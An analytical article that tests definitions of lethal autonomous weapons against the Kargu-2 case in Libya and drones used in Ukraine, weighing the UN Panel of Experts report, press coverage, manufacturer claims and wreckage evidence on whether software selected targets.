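# Whether the Kargu-2 in Libya and drones in Ukraine are "killer robots"

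## What counts as a killer robot

A killer robot, in the popular and campaigning sense, is a weapon that picks and attacks its targets without a human choosing them. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) for roughly the same thing, but states still have no binding definition after more than ten years of talks. People who ask whether such weapons are already in use often cite the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that a 2021 UN report placed in the Libyan civil war, and the drones used in Ukraine.

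Whether the Kargu-2 and the drones used in Ukraine are killer robots depends on two questions. The first is what the machine did and what a person did, which requires evidence about a particular attack. The second is whether a machine that did this meets the definition, which battlefield evidence cannot settle because it is a question about what a word means. The journalist James Vincent faced both questions in a June 2021 article for The Verge, excerpted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He could not establish what had happened in Libya, and concluded that people would go on disagreeing even if they knew.

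### The steps of an attack

Many of the weapons in dispute are loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target and destroy themselves when they hit it. They date from the 1980s, when engineers wanted a weapon that could stay in the air until an enemy air-defence crew switched on its radar. Most now have a camera and a data link, a radio or cable connection that carries video to an operator and commands back to the weapon. The operator watches the video and picks the target. A few need no operator after launch, so a weapon can be a loitering munition whether or not a person chooses its target.

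An attack by such a drone breaks down into five steps, and either a person or software can perform each of them.

1. The drone flies to an area. A pilot steers it there by video, or an autopilot follows a route that someone entered before launch.
2. It searches. The pilot looks around through the camera, or software flies a pattern over the ground and sweeps it with a sensor.
3. Something turns up, and the pilot or the software classifies it. A pilot recognises a tank by looking. Software compares the sensor data with a target profile, a general description such as a radar signal or the shape of a tank.
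4. One particular object or person becomes the thing to attack. This is target selection. A pilot does it by marking a vehicle on the screen. Software does it when a match with the profile is enough to start the attack, though no person has looked at that vehicle.
5. The drone strikes. The pilot flies it in by hand, or software holds the object in view and steers the last stretch. Where a human has already chosen the target, this last piece of software is called terminal guidance.

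Arguments about killer robots are mostly about the fourth step. Few people object to autopilots, and weapons that steer themselves into a target have been common since the fire-and-forget missiles of the 1960s. In mixed arrangements, software can draw boxes around possible tanks and let the operator pick one. The operator then still selects the target, even if hastily.

Even the fourth step is ambiguous. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out that selecting means choosing among alternatives by some criterion, and that in the usual picture of an autonomous weapon, a human supplies the criterion. An operator tells the weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the weapon finds one. If "selection" covers both setting the criterion and finding a match, no weapon selects targets entirely alone. If it covers only finding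 a match, some weapons do, but the term then leaves out the human's part. Sari would rather ask how the operator and the system divide the work. For the cases in Libya and Ukraine, the narrower sense is the useful one because people want to know whether anyone chose the particular truck or soldier.

If a drone's data link is dead, we can infer that nobody could intervene after a certain moment, but not who or what chose the target. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, a jammer cuts the connection two seconds later, and the drone carries on and hits the truck. A human selected that target, although nobody had control at the end. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, likens drones that only lock onto a target and track it to heat-seeking missiles. If the jammer cuts the connection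 before the pilot has marked anything, a drone with no recognition software can crash, hover, turn for home or dive on coordinates it already had. Only a drone with a target profile, and software that will attack on a match, can go on to select a target. Software can also pick a vehicle and dive on it while the link works and the operator watches live video.

### Three definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons in a statement to the UN talks on 3 August 2021, which Rešlová reprints. They are weapons that, "after initial activation, select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Something in the surroundings triggers the weapon by matching a target profile, "a generalized approximation of a type of target", so the user "does not choose the specific target, nor the precise time or place" of the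 strike. This last clause is the most useful part of the definition because it makes the classification depend on what the user leaves open at launch, not on how sophisticated the software is. The ICRC's 2026 wording, which Sari quotes, is shorter but still defines them as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This wording dates from January 2023, and Sari still uses it in 2026. The original 2012 version said "a human operator", and *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition of LAWS to that version. Dropping "human" didn't change the meaning, because the directive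 defines an operator as a person. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons matters more for drones. It covers weapons "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which includes a drone whose only autonomous function is terminal guidance.

The newest wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes in full, characterizes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as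 the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The group's chair put "identify" back into the draft in the winter of 2025–26, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter that follows the talks, mentions concerns that the extra verb would narrow the scope. Presumably, the worry is that if a human has described the target in advance, a state could argue that the human identified it and that the weapon is therefore not a LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, rules out that argument with a sub-paragraph under which a weapon still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

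Before the group adopted paragraph 25, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two understandings on record, according to a United Nations transcript. One concerns groups of targets. A particular enemy formation is a "specific group of targets" if the people planning the attack picked it out themselves. A weapon that works out which objects to attack within a class of targets is still a LAWS. For example, a person has chosen the target if the order is to attack a particular column of tanks on a bridge, but the machine chooses if the order is to attack any tank in a valley. The distinction is close to the one the Pentagon uses to define semi-autonomous weapons.

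The other understanding is that the characterization depends on a weapon's capability. The group declined to adopt proposals that would have tied it to design purpose or primary function. Suppose a drone has one mode in which the pilot marks the target and another in which software finds it. On the chair's reading, the drone is a LAWS whichever mode the pilot uses. The two parts of the opening question can therefore have different answers. A weapon can meet the definition without ever having selected a target, so meeting the definition does not prove an autonomous kill.

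Sari, who also wrote the EJIL: Talk! post, points out that the word "capable" widens the scope considerably, which Sari says is not necessarily a flaw but may have significant implications. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for example, a military weather station whose data is useful to a missile battery but not needed to fire it. Sari argues in the post that under the final wording, sensors and computers in a network might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could send data to one. This breadth matters little for a single small drone that carries its own camera and processor, but it would matter more for drones that share data with one another or with a headquarters.

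Paragraph 25 is also not binding. The chair called it a working characterization. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and that it does not prejudge later understandings. Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that the agreed outcome as a whole had fallen well below Austrian expectations, after a few delegations demanded changes at the last minute. The conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

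### Three weapons to try them on

A land mine explodes when someone steps or drives on it. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is the classic loitering munition. Troops launch it from the ground towards an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours, searching for air-defence radars by their emissions and dropping onto any radar it finds. The third weapon is a drone that can only follow and hit a target its pilot has marked. The verdicts below are readings of the three texts, and a government lawyer could contest several of them.

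| Weapon | What settles the particular target | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | UN paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Whoever sets it off | Mostly fits: the user chooses the place, but neither the victim nor the time | No: the directive does not apply to mines | Doubtful: a pressure plate hardly identifies anything |
| Harpy | A match with a radar signal | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the strike can kill the radar's crew |
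| Drone that follows a marked target | The pilot's choice | Does not fit | Does not fit: semi-autonomous | Does not fit |

The definitions agree on the marked-target drone and nearly agree on the Harpy. They differ on the mine, the oldest and simplest of the three weapons.

### Old weapons or new ones

If the Harpy counts, killer robots are about forty years old. They are older if the Phalanx counts too. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has had in service since 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted. It searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires on targets with no input from an operator during the engagement. Vincent tried a looser definition, "machines that target combatants without human oversight", and found that it also covered land mines. Under any of these definitions, the first killer robot was in use decades before the drones in Libya and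 Ukraine.

People who think that something new has happened therefore tend to add a condition, such as machine learning. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that the Libyan case, if confirmed, would probably be the first known killing by a "machine-learning-based" autonomous weapon. The claim that the case is new depends entirely on that adjective. Machine learning is a fair way to describe a change in technology, but it has little support as part of a definition. None of the three texts above mentions learning, and the UN's disarmament office, quoted in European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), says that a weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous.

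Another possible criterion is that the weapon targets people. This would exclude the Phalanx, which fires at missiles and aircraft, and the Harpy, which dives on radars, but it would still include anti-personnel mines. A definition that covers only recent weapons must also require that the weapon can distinguish people from other objects. The ICRC takes a neater approach. It keeps the definition broad and recommends banning autonomous weapons that apply force directly to people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and strictly regulating the rest.

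UNIDIR set a much stricter standard than any of the official texts. It associated true lethal autonomy with features including the ability to prioritise objectives, adapt complex tactics while operating and make decisions based on the legal principles of conflict. By that standard, a drone that finds and kills a soldier with no human involved might still not qualify, leaving it in what the commentary calls a grey zone between automation and autonomy.

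Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that this remains unresolved because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades, so some people call loitering munitions LAWS and others do not. Usage varies even within single works. Sari introduces the Phalanx as an automated system but says in a footnote that it works autonomously. The Harpy's manufacturer advertises it as an autonomous weapon, though many experts would class it with older, automated weapons.

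In the same article, Elke Schwarz of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control suggested leaving the "slippery and political" argument over definitions and asking what these systems do and how they do it. This is good advice for working out what happened in a given attack, and the five steps are one way to follow it. It is less useful for law, because a treaty that bans or restricts something has to define what it covers. Schwarz described growing support for a ban on systems that can "autonomously identify, select and attack targets", which is itself a definition based on what the systems do.

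Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher whose writing helped bring the Libyan case to public notice, answered the objection that the Harpy did all this long ago by pointing to the difference in sensors. A radar-homing weapon reacts to a signal that very few things emit, and a child walking down the street, as Kallenborn put it, does not carry a high-powered radar in a backpack. A weapon that recognises images might mistake the same child for a soldier. Kallenborn cited research in which changing a single pixel altered what a vision system reported, and added that nobody knew how often such errors occur in real use. Image recognition has improved since that remark in 2021, but the argument still holds because it rests on what the target profile describes. Soldiers and civilians have the same shape, while few things emit a signal like a radar's. The argument concerns how dangerous a weapon is, so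 someone can accept it and still call the Harpy a less worrying kind of killer robot.

Kallenborn also noted that autonomy is hard to detect because it is largely a matter of programming. A drone that selects its own target looks exactly like one flown by a pilot when seen from the ground. UNIDIR made the same observation and added that even taking the weapon apart will not always reveal what it can do.

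## The UN report on Libya and the claim of a first autonomous kill

The claim that an autonomous weapon killed someone in Libya rests on a few sentences in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel is a group of six independent investigators who report to the UN Security Council on breaches of the Libya arms embargo. Most of the 548-page report covers ship movements, cargo flights, frozen assets and militia politics. It mentions autonomous weapons only in paragraphs 60 to 65, a short survey of how illegal arms deliveries had changed the war.

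Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli in April 2019, and by the end of that year he and the UN-recognised government there had reached a stalemate. Turkey signed a military agreement with the government that November, then sent warships, air-defence systems, advisers and drones. The government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020, and by early June its forces had pushed Haftar's troops away from the city. The Turkish weapons included the Kargu-2, a quadcopter from the state-owned company STM. A single soldier can carry it, and it attacks by diving at its target and exploding.

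### What the Panel wrote

In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed these attacks to "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", giving the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems, and to "other loitering munitions". The best known of the combat drones was the Bayraktar TB-2, which is much larger than the Kargu-2 and is flown by a crew on the ground. Because of the "or", the sentence could be true even if no Kargu-2 had hit anything. "Remotely engaged" also suggests a person at a controller, but this is weak evidence because the Panel later calls air attacks in general "remote".

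The Panel was less guarded in paragraph 64. It wrote that retreating units faced "continual harassment" from combat drones *and* lethal autonomous weapons systems, so it evidently believed the government's side had used both. But forces can use a weapon that has an autonomous mode without switching that mode on.

The sentence that made the news comes between these two. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". This describes how the weapons were set up, not an observed strike. A drone that doesn't require a data link may still have one. The word "find" matters most, because a fire-and-forget missile follows a target that a person chose before launch, whereas a weapon that finds its target has to look for one. If the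 Panel picked the word deliberately, it was describing target selection by software and not just terminal guidance. Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) carried NPR's explanation that the phrase refers to a weapon that can guide itself to its target after firing, which leaves out this distinction.

The Panel may not have chosen its terms that carefully. It wrote of autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 "and other loitering munitions", which seems to count all loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. In the article that Rešlová reprints, Vincent complained that this wording blurred the two categories. If the Panel used the label so broadly, we can infer little from it about what a Kargu-2 did.

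The Panel did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2. It came closest in paragraph 64, which mentions "significant casualties", but grammatically the casualties are the Pantsir S-1s, the air-defence missile systems that protected Haftar's troops. The sentence begins with "These", directly after a mention of the Pantsirs, and adds that the losses occurred even when "these" were working in a passive optical mode, which describes missile systems rather than retreating soldiers. Vincent nevertheless took the casualties to be Haftar's forces, as did the UN's French translators, who wrote in the *Rapport final du Groupe d’experts sur la Libye* (2021) that these forces had lost a large number of fighters.

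The translators worked from the English text and presumably knew no more about the battle than Vincent did, although "casualties" is an odd word for wrecked launchers. Either reading leaves it unclear whether the Kargu-2 caused any of the losses, because the campaign also involved howitzers, rocket launchers and combat drones, and the Panel did not attribute losses to particular weapons. The translators also changed the sentence about programming, replacing the weapons' "capability" with a statement that they are actually in automatic homing mode.

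### Sources and dates

The Panel stated that it relied on corroborated evidence and kept to the highest achievable standard of proof, although the pandemic had restricted travel. It visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. It listed its sources for the survey of the war in one footnote on the heading: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. That footnote covers all six paragraphs, so readers can't tell which source supports which claim. Some sentences also have their own notes, but the one about data connectivity doesn't. For the next sentence, on the jamming of Haftar's drones, the Panel cites a confidential source. The Panel could have learned of the programming from a soldier who did it, inferred it from a captured drone or taken it from STM's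 advertising, and these sources would differ greatly in reliability.

Elsewhere the Panel said much more about its evidence. For an air strike that killed cadets at the Tripoli Military Academy in January 2020, it annexed a list of the dead and a technical report in which Libyan army engineers identified a Chinese-made missile from its fragments. For explosions that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir that June, it said its images were too poor to identify the munitions. The paragraphs on autonomous weapons have no such documentation or caveats, probably because the Panel was summarising a campaign to show what the embargo breaches had led to, rather than investigating a particular attack. It also got little help from those who might have filled the gap. Turkey did not give the Panel the detailed information it asked for about arms supplies, and Haftar's liaison officer did not answer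 its letters.

Press reports usually dated the attack to March 2020, but the Panel offered no evidence for that date. The only March date in the passage is 27 March, when the Prime Minister made his announcement, and the Panel wrote that the hunting down came "subsequently". Its table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2. March remains possible, because the government's forces could have fired Kargu-2s before the investigators noticed any.

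The Panel called the Kargu-2 a loitering munition both in that table and in the title of annex 30, a one-page infographic. It left the table's remarks column blank for the Kargu-2, but for the Turkish Anka drone it noted a confidence level above 80 per cent, based on images of wreckage.

The table also lists a Harpy, which the Panel identified on 6 April 2020. The Harpy is a munition that hunts radars without a person choosing its target. The entry records a transfer, not an attack. The Harpy is still a candidate for an autonomous weapon that killed someone in Libya that spring, and its autonomy is much less in doubt than that of the Kargu-2, which the headlines were about.

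### From "quite possibly" to a dead soldier

UNIDIR credits the first reports on the passage, both published in May 2021, to David Hambling, who wrote a hedged story for New Scientist, and Zachary Kallenborn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kallenborn's title, quoted in RobotShop Community's *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?*, was a question followed by the answer "Quite possibly". The claim of a historic first was also conditional, beginning "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack".

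Within days, coverage of the report began to drop its qualifications. On 29 May Axios opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and put "if confirmed" in the next line. It also quoted the Panel as writing that the drone may have "hunted down and ... engaged" the soldiers, leaving out the word "remotely". CNET's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, which Slashdot shared under the same headline, quoted the Panel's sentence without the reference to combat drones and the "or". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots made the same cut in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, but marked it with an ellipsis. Anyone who read only these quotations would think that the Panel had blamed autonomous weapons alone.

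Other outlets went further. Military Africa (2021) reported a single kill, in which a Kargu-2 chased one of Haftar's fleeing soldiers, dived at him and exploded. The Panel's passage doesn't mention this soldier. Business Insider's headline described a "rogue" drone attacking a human "without being instructed to". That is nearly the reverse of the Panel's wording, "programmed to attack", which implies that somebody gave the drone instructions. Kallenborn's own university also overstated the evidence. The first line of George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) refers to a drone "that autonomously attacked soldiers", but a few lines later Kallenborn explains that nobody knows whether it did.

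Some reporters were more careful. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) kept both the "may" and the "or", and reported that the Panel had not recorded any casualties. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) hedged too. None of these outlets, careful or not, added a witness, a video or wreckage. Coverage became more definite, but the evidence was still two paragraphs in the UN report, so the number of articles repeating the claim should not make anyone more confident that it is true.

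### What STM advertised and what it denied

In 2021 STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having both an autonomous and a manual mode. In promotional text that Vincent quoted in the article in Rešlová, STM said that "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" let the drone respond to fixed or moving targets, and gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples. According to UNIDIR, the company also claimed that the drone could tell targets apart by details as fine as facial features. A buyer could easily conclude that the drone would find and attack a person by itself.

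After the headlines, STM described the product differently. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks and can cancel until it does. The EurAsian Times, which relayed the interview, quoted him as limiting the autonomy to "navigational purposes and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles" and adding that "we are not there yet". In terms of the five steps of an attack, he was saying that software flies the drone and classifies what it sees, while a person selects the target. That is technically plausible and consistent with much of the advertising, because a machine that recognises a person still needs an instruction about what to do next.

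İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the story, but said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He insisted that Turkish forces engage only targets they have identified with complete certainty. His denial doesn't fit well with that of Güleryüz, who described the technology as not yet available, whereas Demir described it as something Turkey had chosen not to use. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* is similarly ambiguous, because its headline is about what the drone can do and its opening sentence is about what it did in Libya.

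STM still describes the Kargu both as autonomous and as controlled by an operator. The company now states that the Kargu operates "entirely under operator control", including for target detection and engagement. In a 2025 press release about a Kargu that homes in on radio signals, STM called the product "fully autonomous" and reported in the same passage that it had dived on its target under operator control. That year the company also showed a video in which six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a mock group of soldiers. The swarm then splits automatically, according to STM (2025), with three drones diving at the soldiers and three at the vehicle. The video shows that the company still regards automatic attack on people as a selling point, but it came five years after the fighting in Libya and can't establish what the drones there were able to do.

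Both the advertising and the denials come from people with something to gain. An arms company wants its software to look advanced, and Güleryüz was hoping for export orders in Asia at the time of the interview. Turkey faced the UN allegation in addition to a finding that it had broken the embargo. UNIDIR judged a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence to be about as credible as a malign actor's assurances that a human is always in charge.

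### The dispute among experts

Kallenborn's case starts from facts that few people contested in 2021. The Kargu-2 was in Libya, its maker advertised an autonomous mode, and the Panel, which had military sources, wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link. On this view the only real question, as Kallenborn put it to George Mason University, is "Did one KARGU-2 operator decide to use the autonomous operation against humans?" Since one operator on one day would be enough, there is good reason to think that an autonomous attack could well have happened. But the argument assumes that the mode worked as advertised, which Güleryüz denied, and it doesn't identify a particular attack. Kallenborn told The New York Times that the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that the drone selected targets itself and harmed someone.

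Jack McDonald accepted that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way" but did not think anyone knew whether it had been. In a tweet quoted in Rešlová, he pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were in use in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald and Kallenborn disagree less than the headlines suggested. They differ over how much the Panel implied, and the text gives some support to each. The words "find" and "and" in paragraph 64 favour Kallenborn, but the missing source is a reason to put less weight on either word.

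Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations raised a different objection, telling The New York Times that the Libyan case was "not really" a groundbreaking moment. Loitering munitions had already appeared in several wars, Franke said, and several manufacturers claimed that theirs could act autonomously. The Panel had not explained how independently the drone acted, how much oversight people had or what effect it had on the fighting. Franke could be right about novelty even if a Kargu-2 did kill someone by itself. The objection does not affect Kallenborn's argument about sensors, which does not depend on Libya having been a first.

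UNIDIR thought it "impossible to say" whether the strike had crossed a threshold. It thought the drones could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars and buildings, but lacked the more advanced abilities it associated with true autonomy. It also counted the operators' programming of the mission as a form of human control. But someone who programs a drone to attack any person it recognises in an area has exercised control without choosing the person who dies, and the ICRC's definition depends on that choice.

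Stop Killer Robots mainly argued that technology for targeting people without meaningful human control exists and that states have not regulated it. It called on them to negotiate prohibitions and rules. This argument does not depend on a confirmed kill, or even a confirmed autonomous attack, because governments can sensibly regulate a weapon before anyone has used it. The campaign weakened its position by announcing that the Panel had "revealed" the use of such technology and by trimming the quotation to fit that claim.

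Hitoshi Nasu, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, thought the search for a first victim was misguided from a humanitarian point of view. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that the important questions were whether the drone could tell lawful targets from protected people and whether commanders used it where there were no civilians. The retreat made this particularly difficult, because the law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a camera may not show that a man lying down is unconscious. A commander who used the drone knowing it could not spare such people would be breaking the law, whether or not it was the first of its kind.

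### Telling the two modes apart

The Kargu-2's two modes look the same from the ground, so a soldier under attack could not have told which one was in use. Radio evidence might have shown it. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* objects that the Panel worked mostly at a distance and had no equipment to intercept the drones' communications, so it is hard to see how it could have known that they were operating alone. The objection is fair, since the Panel's sentence is unsourced, but it goes a little too far. The Panel had military sources, and someone who had prepared the drones for launch could have told it how they were set.

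Wreckage may not show whether a drone attacked autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes examining drones after an attack. If a drone has no way of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. If it lacks a chip suited to artificial intelligence, that is strong evidence that it could not have. But a drone with both remote-controlled and autonomous modes needs a receiver and a capable processor, so these tests are unlikely to show which mode it used. The remaining evidence would be that drone's flight log and stored video, which may be hard to recover. A loitering munition destroys itself when it works as intended, so investigators would mostly find ones that failed, and a military drone may encrypt its data or have a self-destruct function.

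Kallenborn also suggests looking for signs of autonomy in how drones behave. Software may react faster than any pilot could, and hundreds of drones that adapt together to events are unlikely to have a person steering each one. The Panel recorded neither reaction times nor the number of Kargu-2s in use. Intercepted orders would be stronger evidence, if an intelligence service had them and was willing to publish them. In the same 2025 article, Kallenborn still cites the Panel's 2021 text for the Libyan attack, and writes that the UN report "alleges" it.

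This weakens the denials as much as the headlines. Güleryüz could know what software STM had delivered, but would have needed logs or testimony to know how each drone was set on the day. Demir vouched for the procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces, but the Panel said that forces affiliated with the Tripoli government carried out the offensive, with support from Turkish advisers. Whoever launched the drones could say more than either official, but the journalists who covered the story in 2021 did not quote such a person. If one was among the Panel's confidential military sources, the Panel did not say so.

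## What drones in Ukraine have been observed to do

Drones in Ukraine are much better documented than the Kargu-2 in Libya. Soldiers film their strikes, engineers on each side take apart the other's wrecked drones, and reporters have spent months with pilots and manufacturers. Most of this evidence concerns terminal guidance to targets that people had marked. A smaller part, mainly from wreckage found since 2025, concerns Russian drones that seem to choose what they hit.

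### Jamming and two ways around it

An ordinary attack drone needs its data link until impact. Jammers break the link by flooding its radio frequencies with noise, and the drone often crashes. The New York Times, in an article reposted online as *Ukranian Drones*, reports that jammers are standard around command bunkers and artillery positions and that some tanks and rocket launchers carry their own. Hills and the curve of the earth can also block the signal when a drone flies low and far from its pilot.

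A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming without any new software. The drone unwinds the cable in flight, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away at any point before impact. Both armies turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025 because they were having trouble with machine vision, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). But the cable adds weight, reduces the explosive load and shortens the flight, as Kateryna Bondar (2026) notes in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a think-tank study based partly on Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

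The other answer to jamming is terminal guidance, which lets a drone complete its attack after it loses its link to the pilot. This helps only if the pilot can fly the drone close enough to mark a target before the video fails. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained to reporters that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so pilots struggled to stay connected from launch. A drone that loses its link that early needs software that can navigate and choose a target without a pilot. Jamming therefore pushes an army beyond terminal guidance, even if it would rather have a person make every decision.

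### One attack with terminal guidance

The New York Times describes a 2025 attack on warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a Russian-occupied village near the border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved in, and jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The pilot, Lipa, and the navigator, Bober, then used a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

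Lipa flew the Bumblebee over the village. Bober compared the camera picture with a digital map, and they agreed on a building to hit. Lipa locked the drone onto it and flipped a switch to hand the drone control. The connection failed during the descent, but the Bumblebee kept correcting its course and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the hit. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

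People took the Bumblebee to the area, searched, recognised the building and selected it, and software carried out only the strike. If the Bumblebee lets its pilot override the software, Lipa could have stopped the attack until the connection failed. After that nobody could have, even if a civilian had walked into view. Underdog, an add-on module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, has such an override. In a field test, a pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car and twice took back control just before impact.

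The time between the last human decision and the explosion has grown. Early Underdog modules could take control of a drone 400 metres from its target, and by summer 2025 they could do so from 2,000 metres. At 70 miles an hour, the top speed the Times gives for small attack drones, the drone would fly for just over a minute after the module took control, up from about 13 seconds.

The Times saw strikes like this one as the beginning of an "era of killer robots". This broad use of the term covers any drone that can finish an attack after its pilot has lost control. The ICRC, the Pentagon and the UN group roughly share a narrower use, in which software also has to select the target. The Bumblebee over Borysivka was a killer robot only in the broad sense.

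### The Lancet-3 and the limits of footage

Russia's Lancet-3, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, brought machine vision to the front in the second half of 2023. In the usual attack, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where operators choose a target and send its position and image to the Lancet. CSIS cites a Lancet operator who can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. He said it "takes over and does the job". Software therefore performs at most the last step of the attack, so the Lancet meets the broad definition but not the narrow one.

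In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War lists this among several reported glitches in the lock-on mode. Presumably nobody chose the debris pile, but a person had chosen the vehicle, so the miss is evidence that the Lancet is unreliable rather than autonomous.

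The failure is also better evidence than a hit of whether a pilot or software was steering, because a hit by a skilled pilot can look almost the same on video as one by good software. A pilot with a clear picture would hardly abandon an armoured vehicle for a heap of rubble, so software was probably steering.

Experts can sometimes tell from a drone's flight path whether a person or software is steering it. ZALA Aero said newer Lancets had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, a task that seems suited to software, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot. Even if they were right, they were judging only the final approach. An operator may have chosen the target minutes earlier, on a screen that the published clip does not show, so footage of a hit seldom establishes who or what chose the target.

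In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had yet used drones with artificial intelligence or machine learning at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called machine vision "raw". His drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. In the same paper, however, the institute reported that Russia was already testing a drone that did not need human approval to strike.

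### The V2U

The institute did not name this drone, but its coloured wings, 3-kilogram warhead and onboard computer match the V2U that CSIS later described. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, at least twice the roughly 400 Lancet launches reported for September 2025. The daily figure is best treated as rough, because it is surprisingly high for a weapon still in testing and the institute did not explain how the launches were counted.

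CSIS judged that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Its best evidence comes from Ukrainian engineers who examined wrecked V2U drones. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for a mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They also carried a computer running software that could recognise vehicles, buildings and human activity, which suggests they were not simply flying to preset coordinates.

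Reports of how V2Us behaved are weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones selecting the target themselves and deciding as a group. But the drones that Ukraine recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. CSIS is more cautious in suggesting that markings painted on the wings may let the drones recognise one another, which it calls an inference.

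If the analysis of the later wrecks is right, software in a V2U performs every step after launch, and the drone meets both definitions. Around the end of 2025, however, The New York Times wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated all the steps of a combat mission in a single weapon. CSIS published its analysis later, in April 2026.

### The Molniya and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

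Some versions of the Molniya, another Russian drone, meet the narrow definition and others don't. Volunteers first built it in garage workshops from foam and plywood, and Russia was using it by May 2024. An early one reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In the mass-produced versions, an operator locks onto a target, and software then tracks it as a moving patch of contrast without recognising what it is. If the drone loses its link to the operator, it completes the attack, much as the Bumblebee did at Borysivka.

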